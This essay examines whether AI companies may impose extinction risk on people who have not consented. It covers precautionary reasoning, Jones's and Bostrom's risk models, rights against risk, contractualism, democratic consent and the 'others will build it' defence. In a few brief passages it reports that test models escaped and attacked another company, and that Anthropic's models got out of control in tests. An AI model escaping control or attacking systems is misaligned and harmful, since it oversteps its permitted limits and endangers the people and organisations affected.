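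In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower version based on John Rawls's work. He argues that preparing for the worst case is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the possible gains they would give up, and face a risky option that could have an outcome they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, which excludes strangers with magic powers. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the conditions, because airlines' safety records are well known and the better job matters to him.

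Extinction is an unacceptable outcome. Experts disagree too widely for any probability to be reliable, but a critic who makes this point can't also treat Hubinger's 10% as a measurement. In 2023, before test models had escaped and attacked another company, it was easier to dispute that the threat was realistic.

The main disagreement is about what people would lose by holding models back. People who give up a technology may not notice what they have lost. Aaronson gives the example of the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They believed they were saving the world from meltdowns, but he argues that by making nuclear power so expensive, they kept countries burning fossil fuels and so helped cause today's climate crisis.

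If a company delays its next model by a year, its customers still have the current one and lose only the improvement. That loss is small for most people, but it could be fatal for a patient whose treatment depends on research the new model would have sped up. If humanity gives up superintelligence for good, however, it may also give up cures for ageing and most diseases. Gardiner's principle is therefore a much better argument for delaying a release than for never building advanced AI. Even as an argument for delay, it assumes that the delay couldn't lead to something equally unacceptable, and a defender of release who expects a more reckless company to take over would deny that.

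### Trading wealth against survival

Economists have tried to calculate how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate, but carries a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. The question is how long society should run it. Another year is worth the risk as long as

δ × *v* < *g*

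where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. From the sums Americans are willing to pay for safety, economists put a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, another year costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings 10% growth, so society should run the AI. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and society should switch it off immediately.

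Even with a 1% risk, society shouldn't run the AI for ever, because *v* rises as people get richer. They have more to live for, and an extra dollar does less for them. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which Jones measures with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, extra wealth loses value much faster, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

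In a second version of the model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking in several cases:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when γ is 2, because money can then add little to the value of life. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's income is then worth 6, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. Someone who risks a life worth 6 for one worth at most 7 should accept no more than a 1 in 7 chance of losing everything, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the possible gain anyway, which lowers the acceptable risk to about 7%.

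Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more, because extra years don't lose value as they add up, the way extra money does. If AI halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter. If society also gives much more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because the longer lives of many future generations then count for more.

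Jones doesn't claim to know whether society should shut AI down, and he calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". He admits that in his model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it leaves nobody to carry on, so they would accept less risk. His model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) added that option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and announced in August 2025 that a coding error had affected the results. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

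A company can't use Jones's figures to defend a single release without some care. The growth and the risk in his model both come from AI that transforms the whole economy. If a company counts only the small risk that its next model adds, it must also count only the small amount of growth that the model adds.

### Risky surgery

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found, much like Jones's more cautious cases, that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Its author was worried to find that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) explores that idea in detail by counting only the interests of people already alive.

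Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease, who could die on the operating table but will certainly die without an operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy whenever

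(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of extending anyone's life, the limit would fall from 97% to about 77%. Discounting future years has a greater effect. A rate of 3% a year, one of those Bostrom uses, would by itself lower the limit to about 44%. With both assumptions, it would be about 7%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and some of his later models allow for this reluctance.

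Most of the paper is about when to launch superintelligence. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Roughly, another year's wait is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the share of people who would die that year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Bostrom's timing models assume that 2.5% of people die each year. Without discounting, humanity should then wait about nine years and launch when the risk is down to 19%.

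But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The higher rate gives the right average lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. It therefore overstates the harm of short delays by a factor of about three. With the real death rate, the best wait under the same calculation is nearly two decades, until the risk is about 6%. Accounting for the ageing of today's population would shorten that wait somewhat.

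Bostrom's conclusions are also less favourable to companies than the 97% suggests. For many settings, he recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He favours pausing at that point because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system. But he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

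In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be keener than the young to launch AI early, because they have less time to wait. Häggström is 58, but he would rather not die in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65.

One objection is that the paper leaves out everyone who might live in the future. Another is that people now alive care about more than how long they will live. They may also want their children to have good lives, or humanity to continue after them. Bostrom accepts much of this. He told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't argue that a view based only on existing people was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. One reader worried that people would still quote the paper in favour of acceleration and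 forget how many moral and practical problems it had set aside.

The argument is also weaker if the benefits can be had another way. Bostrom concedes that if ordinary medicine or more limited AI produced effective treatments for ageing, humanity could reasonably wait much longer, perhaps 50 years. A company that sells a model for drug research could therefore be strengthening the case against building superintelligence, provided that the sales don't help fund its development.

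Bostrom's figure for daily deaths also applies to the earlier example of a release that brings dangerous AI two months closer. If that AI turned out well and prevented nearly all deaths, its arriving two months sooner would save about 10 million people. In that example, the lost preparation caused 27 million expected deaths, on the invented assumption that each year of preparation lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. The gain would outweigh the loss if a year of preparation lowered the risk by less than about 0.8 points. Nobody knows whether the real figure is that low, so people who accept all of Bostrom's values can still disagree about whether to speed up.

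### No agreed limit

In established safety work, people choose a limit before they measure the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the usual order. An organisation first decides what level of risk it will accept, then identifies and analyses the dangers, compares the results with its criteria, and reduces the risk until it meets them. A company that chooses its limit after testing a finished model can choose one that the model already meets.

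The main AI standards don't solve this problem, because most of them are meant for narrow systems that do one job. A standards committee can set a tolerable error rate for software that reads X-rays because it knows what the software is for and who will use it, but nobody can list all the uses of a frontier model.

Standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as dangers. A company using that definition could treat losing customers to a competitor as a risk of holding a model back. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The review mostly uses this second definition because protecting people is the main aim. Under it, lost sales count as a risk only if they lead to someone getting hurt.

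There is no agreed number, but Aaronson's 2%, the British limits, and Jones's limits for growth alone when γ is at least 2 are all lower than the odds Hubinger gives. Justifying a risk as high as his requires something like Bostrom's hope of much longer lives, or Jones's assumption that extra wealth hardly loses its value as people get richer. But a company can still say that its own release adds only a small part of that risk, and no standard specifies how small that part has to be, or whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole industry.

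## Imposing risk on people who have not consented

Some critics object less to the size of the risk than to who bears it. Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. He asks you and two of your family members whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no, and he waits. Häggström contrasts him with OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025 after asking few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

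The jump would be foolish whether or not the driver asked. If each of the four people has 40 years left, a crash would take about 84 million minutes of life from them in total, and the jump saves 20 minutes. The jump makes sense only if the chance of a crash is below roughly 1 in 4 million. To test whether consent matters in its own right, suppose the chance is 1 in 100 million. The jump is now worth the risk, but passengers might still resent a driver who tried it without asking. But 1 in 100 million is about the risk of a death in one mile of ordinary driving in America, and drivers don't ask before every mile. A critic who says that AI companies need everyone's consent has to explain which risks people may impose without it.

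### A right not to be put at risk

Robert Nozick raised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people have rights that others may not override just to produce better results. This easily explains why killing someone is wrong, but not why it is wrong to do something that only might kill them. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (2024) describes a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The chamber is empty and the neighbour never finds out, so the neighbour is unharmed, but the man has surely wronged him.

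The obvious explanation is that people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. David McCarthy defends this view in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). It helps critics of AI companies because it implies that releasing a dangerous model wrongs people immediately, even if it never harms anyone.

Judith Jarvis Thomson was more doubtful. According to McCarthy, she cautiously suggested in *Imposing Risks* that it is hard to see what is wrong with judging a risky act by what it actually causes. On that view, a release that happened to do no harm might have been permissible all along. But a company can't use the results to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't know them yet.

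The main difficulty with a right against risk is that nearly everything people do puts somebody at risk. Driving past a house slightly endangers the people inside, and so does making toast next door, since the toaster might start a fire. If everyone has a right against every risk, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Such a right would also forbid releasing a harmless-looking model that reads X-rays. People who want to act have rights too, so Klaus Steigleder looks for principles that respect both those who impose risks and those who bear them in *Risk and Rights* (2012).

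McCarthy answers that rights aren't absolute. Suppose you are on holiday, and I need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I must make up for it later. I may not take it if I want it only for pleasure, or if you need it to save your own life. So whether I may infringe a right depends on how much good that does and how much it harms the person who has the right. He measures how bad a risk is for that person by its expected harm, so very little good is enough to justify a drive in the country. Speeding needs a stronger reason, such as a critically injured passenger, and hardly anything justifies exposing a stranger to heavy radiation.

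For AI companies, this means that they must justify a release to everyone it endangers, and the benefits must clearly exceed the risk. That is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't forbid every release. McCarthy also thinks that even when the benefits are large enough, people should usually ask for consent before imposing a risk, unless asking would be too hard. He says it often is, because nobody knows who will bear the risk or because too many people will. When the risk is extinction, a company knows exactly who bears it, because everyone does. It can't ask them all, but it could ask their governments.

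Martin Smith objects that my right not to be put at risk is hardly worth calling a right if my neighbour's wish for toast can outweigh it. Philosophers have therefore tried other solutions.

### Paying for the risk

One fix is to let people impose risks if they compensate those who bear them. McCarthy describes two ways to do this. I could pay you for the risk itself, such as $10 for a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100. Or I could pay you the full $100 only if the loss happens. He prefers the second because it needs far fewer payments and nobody has to work out the odds. If I impose a 1 in 10,000 risk many times, I would pay on average once every 10,000 times.

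Compensation works for car crashes, but after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Even for lesser catastrophes, a company's promise to pay may be worth little. IBTimes Australia reported that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of an AI catastrophe for which it could not get insurance.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance. Suppose a release adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of extinction. At the British government's rate of about £2 million for each death prevented, the company would owe every person £2,000, or £16 trillion in total. If the added risk were one in a million, it would owe £2 each, or £16 billion. A large AI company might be able to pay that, though nobody has proposed it, and sending people £2 would not mean they had consented.

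Nozick saw a further problem with letting people do harm as long as they pay afterwards. If the law let anyone break a stranger's arm for a fixed fee, everyone would be afraid, and people whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for their fear. People who already lie awake worrying about AI get none either.

*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* suggests a stricter rule that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone could realistically repair. Extinction is the clearest case of irreparable harm. But an ordinary death is irreparable too, so a rule against risking irreparable harm would forbid driving unless it made an exception for small risks.

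### Setting a threshold

Another fix is to say that people have a right only against risks above some probability. This would allow someone to make toast, which puts others at very little risk, but forbid playing ordinary Russian roulette on another person. The threshold would apply to what one person may do to another, unlike the limits regulators set on the danger of a product or an industry.

McCarthy shows that a threshold for each person's risk can permit the more harmful of two acts when many people share the risk. Suppose the threshold lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. A man wants to dump a poisonous chemical. If he puts it in a pond, his one neighbour has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. If he puts it in a river, a million people each have a 1 in a million chance of dying. Under the threshold, he may use the river but not the pond, although using the river causes 100,000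 times as many expected deaths. An AI company that added one in a million to everyone's risk of death would also stay below the threshold while causing 8,000 expected deaths.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised a different objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, whom you can stop only by shooting him. You may shoot him if he means to kill them, but not if he is innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you may shoot only if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and that the chance is 4%. Now suppose there are two such skiers, each threatening a different group. Each shooting is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is nearly 8%, so apparently you may not shoot both.

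Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that moral constraints protect each person separately. Each skier has a claim not to be shot on weak evidence, but the presence of another skier doesn't strengthen that claim, so you may shoot both. This seems a good answer about skiers, but it doesn't help AI companies. The same people bear the risk of every release, so each person's total risk grows.

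Low odds may not excuse an act either. Suppose the man with the sleeping neighbour first picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of killing his neighbour is now 1 in 600,000, but what he does is still outrageous. McCarthy explains this by the man's intentions, since the point of Russian roulette is to put somebody at risk. Martin Smith disagrees, and imagines that someone offers the man a slice of toast to play. The man then isn't trying to endanger his neighbour and only wants the toast, but what he does is hardly any better. If Smith is right, AI companies can't defend a release just by pointing out that they mean well.

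Martin Smith thinks the difference lies in whether the death would need a special explanation. If the neighbour dies because somebody made toast, people will look for faulty wiring or a gas leak, whereas a death from a bullet needs no such explanation. On his account, death is a normal outcome of Russian roulette, however many revolvers there are, and a highly abnormal outcome of making toast. He proposes that people have a right that others not do things to them when harm would be a normal outcome.

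If one of today's weaker chatbots killed everybody, that would take a great deal of explaining. But a critic like Samin thinks that if a company built a superhuman model without knowing how to control it, our survival would need explaining instead. Critics can therefore object without defending any figure for the odds of disaster. Their argument won't persuade anyone who doesn't already share their view of the danger, though, because people who disagree about how AI models work will also disagree about which outcomes are normal. The account also makes it harder for a company to plead ignorance. Martin Smith suggests that the man making toast isn't fully responsible for the fire because he knew nothing about the wiring, but a company that knew its safeguards were weak couldn't say that.

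*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* concludes that thresholds and compensation both face serious practical problems, and that paralysis seems to defeat the right against having risk imposed unless someone finds an adequate threshold.

### A fair exchange of risks

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that a model of risk based only on probabilities and the value of outcomes is insufficient because it leaves out who takes each risk or imposes it on somebody else. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

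This explains why driving is permissible. Other drivers put me at risk, but I put them at risk too, under the same rules. Even if I never drive, I depend on ambulances and deliveries. The benefits of driving generally don't go to one group while the risks fall on another, and where they do, that is a good reason to change the rules.

AI companies can meet part of this condition. Their staff would also die in an extinction, and released models help many people. But the risks aren't mutual, because a farmer with no internet connection isn't endangering anyone in San Francisco. The gains are also very uneven. An employee with company shares might become rich, while the farmer may get little unless AI leads to cheap medicines that reach his village.

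Hansson's condition also requires the system to work to each person's advantage, so a large total benefit isn't enough. A company might satisfy it by sharing its profits widely or by giving poor countries cheap access to its models, which would weaken the complaint about fairness. But if the chance of extinction were anything like Hubinger's 10%, cheap access seems unlikely to make up for it. Only a benefit as large as the much longer lives in Bostrom's model might be enough.

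### What people could reasonably reject

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also looks at people one by one. An act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To decide this, contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against allowing the act with the strongest complaint any one person has against forbidding it, without adding up different people's complaints. In Scanlon's example, a technician trapped in a television station is suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Scanlon concludes that he should be rescued however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

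Contractualists disagree about when to assess people's complaints about risks. Johann Frick assesses them by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, a view called *ex ante* contractualism. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save every child but will leave each without the use of a leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The second vaccine plausibly gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks we may choose it.

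Others judge the outcomes afterwards, a view called *ex post* contractualism. If we choose the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will die. Each of them has a much stronger complaint than a child who walks with difficulty, so we should choose the first. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends this view as a live option but admits that it seems to forbid many valuable activities, such as building roads, because a country that builds them can be nearly certain that someone will die on them.

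Both answers have problems. Jussi Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that judging beforehand makes too much depend on whether we know who will be harmed. If doctors knew which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, those children would have a decisive complaint, even though the same number would die. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that Frick's approach can't explain why victims of risky but useful practices should get reasonable compensation. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that if contractualists consider only expected outcomes, it becomes unclear how their theory differs from adding up costs and benefits. Suikkanen would count both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live with.

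*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting a complaint by the objective risk, rather than by the risk estimated from what people know. Suppose the vaccine fails only in children with a certain gene. Each child's objective risk is then already 0 or 100%, even though nobody knows which. The objective risk from a finished AI model may likewise already be settled if training has left it with hostile aims. People may then have a much stronger complaint against its release than one based on the official odds, but nobody could know this when the company has to decide.

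### When everyone dies together

Judging a risk beforehand and judging it afterwards disagree much less when the risk is extinction. In the vaccine case, each child has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, but it is practically certain that some child will. If a release carries a 1% chance of extinction, each person has a 1% chance of dying from it, which is also the chance that anyone will. Someone who judges by outcomes, but discounts each complaint by the chance that anyone will end up with it, should therefore reach the same answer as Frick.

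Extinction also leaves no survivors who benefit from what killed the victims. When a delivery van kills a pedestrian, other people go on enjoying fast deliveries, and her family can fairly say that she died for their convenience. The lack of such survivors weakens the complaint that the risk of extinction is unfair, though people can still object that a company risked their lives. This reasoning applies only if everyone dies. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic that killed 100 million people, the survivors would keep whatever benefits AI had given them. Even if everyone eventually died, shareholders could enjoy years of wealth first.

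Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that, under contractualism, people who would never be born have no complaint against extinction, because they never exist to be harmed. On her view, causing extinction is wrong mainly because of what it does to people who exist. A contractualist therefore can't appeal to the enormous numbers of future lives that make extinction look so bad in some expected-value calculations.

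Existing people may still have different complaints about the same release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release adds a 0.1% chance that everyone dies soon, but also gives a woman with two years to live a 1% chance of a cure that would add 30 years. On average, she gains about 110 days. A healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left loses about 22 days to the added risk and gains perhaps 4 from better medicine later, so he is about 18 days worse off. Her complaint against holding the model back is much stronger than his against releasing it. Contractualists who judge complaints before the outcome is known, and don't add them up across people, should apparently allow the release.

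Adding up the days gives the opposite answer. If there are 10 million patients like her, together they gain about 3 million years of life, but if nearly eight billion other people lose 18 days each, they lose close to 400 million years. So a critic who turns to contractualism because it protects individuals may find that it favors the patient over the people put at risk.

The critic has two good replies. First, the company could give the model to medical researchers without selling it to everybody. If that would help the patient nearly as much at less risk, she has little complaint against withholding the public release. Second, she wants strangers to risk their lives for her, while the young man only wants to be left alone. Many people think this difference should count in his favour, but a contractualist who agrees has to decide how much. If the chance of a cure were 0.1% instead of 1%,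 the patient would gain only about 10 days, and the young man's complaint would be stronger than hers however much the difference counted.

### Asking eight billion people

Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a patient who needs risky heart surgery leaves out consent. When someone in the LessWrong thread made a similar comparison, another participant answered that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation without the patient's consent does wrong, even if the odds favored operating. Doctors do operate without consent on unconscious patients who will otherwise die, but they do so because they can't ask those patients, and humanity can be asked.

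In medicine, a patient may usually refuse treatment. Häggström doubts that this rule can work for large engineering projects, citing Hansson's argument in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). If every person affected can veto a project, the rule amounts to a ban on projects that affect many people. Even if only one person in a million refused, a release that affected all eight billion people would face 8,000 vetoes. If people can't veto the project, some of them have no way to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is misleading to say that they gave informed consent. Refusing to use ChatGPT, for example, would not let someone opt out of human extinction.

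People might also be able to veto withholding a model. If the patient in the earlier example could veto any policy that took away her chance of a cure, she could veto a decision not to release the model. If someone else vetoed the release, the company could neither release the model nor withhold it. Critics can avoid this by allowing vetoes only against acts that create new dangers, but that rule would still have stopped most of the technology that keeps people alive today.

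Häggström concludes that companies need democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is the central campaign issue and voters understand it well, and he says nothing like this exists. His standard is demanding, since voters rarely understand any issue well and elections rarely centre on a single issue. Under a more practical version, an elected legislature would set limits on dangerous models and a regulator would license the models that meet those limits. People who live near a nuclear power station can't individually veto it, but they can vote for the politicians who decide whether it operates.

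A defender in the LessWrong thread argued that governments were right to rush out COVID-19 vaccines without asking every citizen, even though this might have helped resistant strains to spread. He anticipated the reply that voters had elected those governments, and pointed out that nobody had elected the vaccine manufacturers. The manufacturers did, however, have authorisation from regulators, which an AI company lacks when it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

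It is also unclear who should vote. Most of the leading companies are American, but only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. An American election could authorise a risk to Americans, but not to people in Nigeria or Indonesia, and children everywhere would have no vote. An international agreement would be better, though many of the governments that might sign it aren't democratic. Perhaps consent to a worldwide risk could never be complete, but a law passed after open debate would still be far better than a decision by a company's board.

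### What the polls show

Häggström believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites press reports of two YouGov polls, both commissioned by groups that campaign for tighter control of AI. In the 2023 poll, 63% of Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In the 2025 poll, 60% of people in Britain would ban the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release.

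The results make it hard for any company to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to let it build superintelligence. They are much weaker evidence of what people think about today's models, since someone can want a ban on superintelligence and still be glad to have a chatbot. The British question about proof of safety is about release, but people who want proof in the abstract may change their minds if it means waiting two years for a product they like. Neither poll shows what people would think after hearing both sides at length or covers the countries where most people live.

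Choosing to use a model doesn't necessarily mean consenting to the risk it poses, though defenders might point to the hundreds of millions of people who choose to use these models every week. If I stop using one, the risk to me hardly changes, so it can be sensible to use it while wishing that nobody had built it, just as people drive to work in cities where they would happily vote for fewer cars.

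Samin appeals instead to what eight billion people would do if they knew what many LessWrong users know. He thinks they would focus on the threat to their lives. He may be right, but defenders of release can equally say that people who understood the possible cures would want companies to hurry. Hypothetical agreement is a poor substitute for actual agreement, since everyone tends to imagine that well-informed people would agree with them.

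### Asking to be shut down

One participant in the LessWrong thread argued that building a potential doomsday machine is wrong even when it might reduce the overall danger. But he allowed a possible exception for a company that loudly told the public what it was building and seriously lobbied and advertised for the government to shut down its whole industry. If nobody stopped the company, it could then carry on and try to make things go better. He first called this acceptable, but later changed that to "only morally murky".

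His opponent thought this settled the argument. Both now accepted that a company could build something so dangerous if it had good enough reasons, and they disagreed only about which reasons qualified. A third participant said he had missed the point. The public warning was more like asking for consent, because a society that knows the danger and leaves the company alone has, in a sense, agreed. It wasn't meant as evidence that the company would do more good than harm.

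The opponent then found the idea fairly reasonable but doubted that it would work in practice, because governments often don't do what informed citizens want. A fourth participant warned that making the request would not entitle a company to build a doomsday machine. The proposer confirmed that his main point was instead that people shouldn't trust their own calculations when these imply that they should break a serious moral rule.

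One important weakness in the comparison with consent is that the company doesn't wait for an answer. A surgeon who asks to operate has to wait if the patient doesn't reply. Under the proposal, the company goes ahead unless someone stops it, which treats a legislature's delay or deadlock as consent. Asking to be stopped still has some value. It removes any complaint that the company hid the danger, and it strengthens the company's opponents. It also goes against the company's own interests, which is a reason to believe the request is sincere. And the company is asking for the whole industry to stop, not just itself. Whether the rule against building such a machine should still apply when rivals would do worse is a separate question.

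The proposer didn't think any company met his standard, and none seems to meet it now. In 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised a New York safety bill as too broad and warned that it could cost smaller companies millions of dollars in fines for minor violations. The bill's author replied that it covered only companies spending more than $100 million on computing for final training runs. A company that lobbies against limits can't treat their absence as permission, even if it honestly thinks the bill is badly written.

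Anthropic has since moved closer to the proposal. Amodei now wants a law to regulate the pace of the whole industry, including Anthropic, though he still opposes a pause.

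## The defence that others will build it anyway

AI companies can answer the complaint that nobody consented to the risk by arguing that if one company stopped, another would impose the same risk or a greater one, so the people complaining would be no safer. A commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that someone at Anthropic might put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most things a human can, and 30% if another company is.

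This argument goes further than the common excuse that it makes no difference who does something. A company is fully replaceable if others would do exactly what it does if it refrained. In that case, its taking part does no harm but also no good. The imagined employee thinks Anthropic is only partly replaceable, because whoever took its place would be less careful. If that's true, Anthropic has a moral reason to stay as well as a commercial one.

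### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic describes its position in much the same way. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, the company writes that it "occupies a peculiar position" because it is developing what might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one developer builds it, so developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. In September Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

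The 15% and 30% suggest that a careful company helps mainly by winning. In his November essay, Amodei puts more weight on such a company's influence over its rivals, which he calls the Race to the Top. He says the phrase doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. He thinks this behaviour could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

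### When staying lowers the risk

Suppose the commenter's invented figures are right. Let *q* be the chance that the careful company gets to AGI first if it stays in the race, and let *s* be the number of percentage points its presence adds to the risk by speeding everyone up. If it leaves, the risk is 30%. If it stays, the risk is

*q* × 15% + (1 − *q*) × 30% + *s*

so staying lowers the total only if *s* is below 0.15*q*. If *q* is 25%, the limit is 3.75 percentage points. With an *s* of 2 points, the risk is 28.25% if the company stays, which is slightly better than 30%. With an *s* of 5 points, it is 31.25%, and the company should leave.

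Leaving might also persuade others to stop. Suppose it has some chance of causing a general halt, in which nobody builds the system and the risk is zero. When *s* is 2 points, leaving is better if that chance is above about 5.8%, because 1.75 is 5.8% of 30. The comparison depends on how much leaving raises the chance of a halt. A company may believe it can do more to bring about a halt from the frontier, where governments listen to it. In that case, the possibility of a halt is a reason to stay.

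Samin pointed out that building AGI first doesn't automatically prevent others from building it later. Suppose the careful company is first and survives its 15% risk, but a rival then builds its own system with another 15% risk. The total risk when the careful company wins is then 27.75%, only slightly below 30%, and *s* has to be below about 0.6 points. Influence on rivals raises this limit. If the careful company's example cut its rivals' risk from 30% to 26%, *s* could be as high as 6.75 points in the original calculation. A company that is unlikely to win therefore depends heavily on influence, which may be why Amodei emphasises it.

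But Anthropic's influence can also make things worse. If other companies copy its good practices, they may also follow it when it weakens one, as it did when it dropped its promise to pause.

### Which of these numbers anyone can estimate

The chance of being first is the easiest to estimate, because people can compare the companies' current models, staff and computing power. In September 2026 the newsletter writer Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. But people still have to guess which company will lead when AGI arrives.

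There is some evidence about *s*. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and companies' conduct suggests that releases make rivals hurry, but nobody has converted this evidence into percentage points of risk.

Nobody can measure the 15% or the 30%. The defence depends only on the gap between them, but the events of 2026 give some reason to think that 15 points is too large. Anthropic's models had also got out of control in tests, though less seriously than the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss that attack as one company's failure. This is sensible, but hard to reconcile with the belief that Anthropic's AGI would be half as dangerous as its rivals'. If the gap were 5 points, a company with a 25% chance of winning could lower the risk by at most 1.25 points by staying in the race.

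The gap also depends on what people fear. Someone who fears that a dictator will use AI to dominate the world has good reason to care who builds it, but the builder's nationality matters much less if the danger is that nobody can control the system. *The Hopium Wars* criticises a strategy that Amodei had supported, in which democracies secure a clear lead in powerful AI, and warns that if America and China race to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". That warning is too strong if one country would take much more care than the other. But a democratic government that cuts corners to win could lose the extra caution that made its victory seem safer.

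### If one company stopped

Participants in the thread disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic alone dropped out. Some expected progress to slow because Anthropic's engineers would lose access to its money and computers, and rivals would have less reason to rush. But many of the engineers would probably join those rivals. A machine-learning expert who had left the field about ten years earlier to work on safety said he still couldn't tell how much difference leaving had made.

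The main hope was that the decision would shock people. Nobody in the thread could think of a company that had given up a multibillion-dollar business because it might cause human extinction. One participant thought this would send a much clearer message than OpenAI's board did when it fired Sam Altman in 2023 and hardly explained why. Others feared that the company most open to moral criticism would leave, and that the remaining companies would care less about safety on average and no longer have a careful competitor to make them look bad.

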